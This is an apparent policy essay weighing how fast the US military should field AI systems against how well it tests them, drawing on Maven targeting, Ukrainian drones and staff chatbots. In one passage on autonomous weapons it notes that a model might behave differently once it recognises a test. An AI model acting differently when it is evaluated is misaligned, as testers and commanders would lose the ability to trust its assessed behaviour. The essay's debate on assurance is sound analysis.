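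The board cannot waive the law, and Courtney points out that the 2026 defence act contains binding requirements on AI security and assessment. But much AI testing rests on policy and guidance. Even the directive on autonomous weapons is department policy rather than statute.

In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", and also made assurance one of its four pillars. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* emphasises the new restraints, including protection against models with undetected flaws. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum drops its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum makes no office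 responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. That objection is slightly harsh, because the memorandum gave named officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, though without specifying who would have time to use them.

### Four premises, and the price of a month

The argument for speed has four premises:

1. Military AI is a race, so the side that adopts it faster gains an advantage.
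2. Delay costs lives, and could cost a war.
3. Use in the field reveals faults faster than testing does.
4. Armed forces can correct those faults before they do grave harm.

There is plainly some kind of race. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones, and that Ukraine's president has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. China may be a harder rival than Russia. *Inside Ukraine’s Battlefield Innovation Loop* (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, 2026) says Ukraine can stay ahead of Russia because Russia adapts slowly, whereas China could match American innovation and outproduce the United States.

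It is less clear that getting a new model first wins the race. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they argue that an advantage comes from using a capability widely. A model can be on a portal within 30 days without changing how anyone works. In May 2026 the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. If each supplier released a model every three months, the department would have to field a new one about every 11 days.

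The evidence that delay leads to deaths is uneven. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, recounts a Maven team member's later claim that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Nobody can check that claim. Early Maven once spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections at that stage were wrong.

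Ukraine offers better evidence. Its forces retrained publicly available models on combat data and put them on drones, which raised the odds of hitting a target three- or four-fold, according to research described by Breaking Defense (2025). These drones often needed one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. A unit that waited six months for them would have wasted many drones and probably lost people too.

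How much harm a delay does depends on what troops use in the meantime. Without the new software, a pilot whose radio link kept failing often missed. When a supplier updates an aid that already works, troops can keep using last month's version while they wait. If the old version finds 90% of vehicles and the new one 92%, waiting a month means missing two more vehicles in every 100. Much of what the 30-day rule speeds up is this kind of update.

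Suppose a new aid would save two lives a week by spotting ambushes, but has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would kill 100 people. An eight-week test that catches 70% of such faults would prevent seven deaths on average, but the delay would lead to 16 deaths. A one-week test that catches half of them would prevent five deaths on average, and the delay would lead to two. The best choice is therefore to test for a week and then field the aid. But if the brigade already has an older aid that saves 1.8 lives a week, the new one would save only 0.2 more. An eight-week delay would then lead to only 1.6 deaths, and the longer test would be the better choice.

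### Fixing faults at the front

The best support for the premise that use reveals faults quickly also comes from Ukraine. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk describe how a platoon commander operating an uncrewed ground vehicle can send the manufacturer a 15-second video of a failure on a messaging app and, in ideal conditions, receive a correction within days. The fastest companies send engineers to the front. Slower ones keep the same design for months at a time and test on their own ranges with their own pilots, so they learn less about why their products fail in combat. Based on interviews with soldiers and developers, *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends continuous testing, with engineers, soldiers and repair crews in direct contact.

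The same study gives the example of Excalibur, a mature American guided artillery shell whose accuracy fell from 70% to 6% under Russian jamming during Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Excalibur isn't AI, but its decline shows that a force can't test a weapon once and rely on the result for the rest of a war.

These examples mostly involve failures that anyone can see, such as a vehicle stopping or a drone missing. When a ranking leaves out the most important target, there is no visible sign of the failure. The examples also involve fairly simple AI. Much of it is software that steers a drone through the last few hundred metres after a pilot has chosen the target, and Kostiuk and colleagues found that people kept control of lethal decisions. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at CNAS, told Jacobsen in an interview that early AI autonomy in the war adapts poorly to fast-changing conditions.

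Ukraine's experience is not an argument for abolishing certification. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk want Ukrainian firms to keep their fast design cycles while Western partners provide money and certification, and they call these strengths complementary.

The weakest premise is that forces can correct faults before those faults do grave harm. Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to reporting that Kane and Chaudhry cite. If 1% of such a list were wrong, it would contain about ten mistakes, and a correction that took three days would arrive after the strikes. The Minab school was hit on the first day. Fielding a system first and fixing it later suits faults that do gradual damage, such as wasting drones, but not faults that kill people on the first day.

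General Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, raised a related objection at a CNAS event, calling it "risky" to rush systems into the field for fear of losing to China. Shanahan said forces will discover in battle that the systems do not work as intended, and an enemy will try to counter them. But Shanahan also said that AI has to be updated during a conflict or it will go stale, and might then be worse than having none, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Both warnings fit the Excalibur case, and together they are reasons for testing that is quick enough to keep up with such updates. A board that waives tests does not provide that.

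The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which opened in October 2026, is meant to speed up the approval of suppliers' software, and the Army plans to have frontier models do some of the security testing, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). Faster checks could save months and still produce the evidence. But security testing won't show whether an image aid can recognise a missile launcher, so somebody would have to speed up the tests for that as well.

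### Do people adopt checked systems faster?

Some critics of the strategy think it will fail to deliver the speed it aims for. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, and then bypass it in the field. On this view, assurance speeds adoption, and skipping it saves a few weeks at the start but loses years later.

Maven's history gives this some support. The project began in April 2017 with orders to field AI by the end of the year. The team met the deadline in Somalia, but the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found ways to use it with a contractor's help, and by 2018 Maven was at more than 60 sites. Kraus suggests that its breakthrough came only in 2022, when American staff used it to send Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day. The software therefore reached its first users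 about four years before it proved itself in a major war, though advocates of speed can fairly reply that the early failure was how the team learned.

A foreign product may not get so many years. Ukrainian security service fighters reportedly found that Altius drones from the US company Anduril crashed and missed their targets, and dev.ua reports that Ukraine's forces stopped using them in 2024. Two more crashed in US tests in November 2025, according to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril's spokesperson told Reuters that test failures were a natural and intentional part of improving a system. That is a good defence of crashes on a test range, and a good reason for failures to happen there rather than in combat.

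The staff chatbots are strong evidence on the other side. GenAI.mil had more than 800,000 users about a month after it opened, an official said in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Rogelberg reports that the number of people using commercial AI tools across the department grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Few of them can have held off using the tools until there was an assurance case. Maven's classified use rose 89% from one month to the next during the Iran war, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

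Experiments and surveys do not settle the question. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an AI adviser when they heard that it had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to members of the public. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools to do a job by hand, and only 9% trusted AI with complex tasks. The survey came from a company that helps firms adopt software, and the company did not ask whether assurance would have changed anyone's mind. A proper test would be to give similar units the same tool, some with published test results and some without, and compare how much they used it a year later.

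The evidence is mixed most likely because users abandon products when they can see them fail. Soldiers stop using a drone that crashes, so assurance probably speeds the adoption of drones. But a chatbot that writes plausible paragraphs gains users whether or not the paragraphs are right. Assurance may do nothing to speed the adoption of such chatbots, but it is more necessary because users won't abandon a bad one on their own.

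Removing barriers does not guarantee speed either. The strategy set July 2026 as the deadline for first demonstrations of its seven leading projects. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and had said nothing publicly about the projects' status by mid-August, but they don't establish why.

### Uses that nobody can assure

Some people think armed forces should never use AI in certain ways, however slowly they proceed. Their reasons are often ethical, but a lack of evidence can also be reason enough. Suppose a frontier model were to choose and attack people without human approval. Testers would have to show how rarely it attacked the wrong people when an enemy was trying to deceive it, even though the model might behave differently once it recognised a test. If no available method can show this, the assurance case fails even if the testers get another year, and the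 force should not put the weapon into service.

Opponents of autonomous weapons have spent over a decade at the United Nations without getting even an agreed definition of autonomy, as Kraus notes. Anthropic sought contract terms that would prevent the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose, Vincent reported. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026. A later appeals court decision prompted a group of former officials to ask for reconsideration, Vincent (2026) reported in October.

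The department has a reasonable claim to decide how its AI is used, because a government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters for how it fights. The June memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, which any commander would want. But agreeing to limits before purchase is different from letting a company disable a system during a battle. Hegseth's strategy requires "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services, which would stop a supplier from ruling out a lawful use that it believes its model cannot handle.

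General Chris Donahue, who led the first US unit to use Maven heavily for Ukraine, gave Manson the usual argument against restraint: "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." That is a strong reason to want autonomous weapons that work, but it doesn't make an unreliable weapon reliable. The case for restraint is weaker for narrow uses, since testers may be able to support a claim about a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles over open sea. It is also weaker if people are too slow to defend themselves and would certainly die without the weapon.

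### A chatbot, an agent and a targeting aid

One compromise between these positions is to match the checks to the harm a fault could cause. Wallin, of CNAS, worries that the department will slow itself down by "lumping everything together", and says that testers should treat a personnel tool very differently from a weapon. The table applies this approach to three systems. The checks are suggestions, not current US practice.

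| | Staff chatbot | Logistics agent | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical serious fault | A false statement in a report | A cancelled delivery that someone needed | A civilian building on the target list |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually | If they notice before the lorries leave | Not after the strike |
| Main check before use | A fixed set of typical tasks | Two weeks beside human planners, plus hard limits | Tests on each type of target and a trial with crews |
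| Is 30 days enough? | Yes | Often, for a limited role | Only for small changes |

The chatbot fits the strategy best. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. If an expert spent another 20 hours checking the draft, the office would still save 175 hours. Testers could run a new model through standard tasks overnight, release it to a few thousand volunteers and then open it to everyone. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join the portal, but both arrived on 31 August 2026, so even with the chatbot the department moved much more slowly than it wanted.

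However, the risk depends on the use rather than the product. A clerk can safely ask a chatbot to fill in a travel form, but using the same chatbot to summarise a casualty's allergies requires a much better check.

Suppose planners watch the logistics agent propose 800 orders over two weeks without letting it send any. If one order in 100 would do serious damage, they will almost certainly see an example. If only one in 1,000 would, there is a 45% chance that they see none, even assuming the orders are independent. The agent therefore also needs a separate program that blocks any order that would affect medical deliveries. With that limit in place, the force could let it send small orders after two weeks and gradually expand its authority.

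The targeting aid needs the slowest route. According to CSIS, a user of Maven Smart System can select a weapon and order a strike within the platform. One officer in Manson's book described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The Pentagon is reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal, according to the Brennan Center, so a fault might weaken one of the checks meant to catch it. A new model has to complete a fresh set of clean trials, and the force can keep using the old version until it does. If that takes 90 days instead of 30, the force waits two more months for any improvement the new version offers.

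The compromise has two problems. First, error and delay can both carry high stakes. With an aid that warns of incoming drones, a missed warning can kill people, and so can a month's delay in fielding it. Such an aid should get short, intensive tests and then close monitoring. Second, somebody has to rate the stakes of each use, and a team in a hurry has every reason to rate its own project low. Rating is harder still on a shared platform. Officials now use Maven for logistics, supply chain and budgeting data as well as targeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). An agent that reviewers approved for moving spare parts could supply information to a strike plan without anyone having rated that use.

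### More faults for users to find

Fielding a system faster leaves more of its faults for users to find. Suppose a new model has 100 faults and a full test finds 80. If users catch 30% of the other 20, 14 remain. If a shorter test finds only 50, users would have to catch 72% of the rest to leave the same 14. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Speed therefore makes detection by users much more valuable, but users are unlikely to make up for everything a shorter test misses.

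Anyone who accepts the strategy's argument should want users to be trained and have a working way to report faults before the 30-day rule takes full effect. The department has instead put speed first. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reports that a training board was still drafting "very basic" AI requirements for personnel a year after GenAI.mil opened. The CDAO already has to report monthly on how fast its leading projects field their systems. It could also report how many days pass between a user reporting a fault and that user's unit receiving a corrected version.
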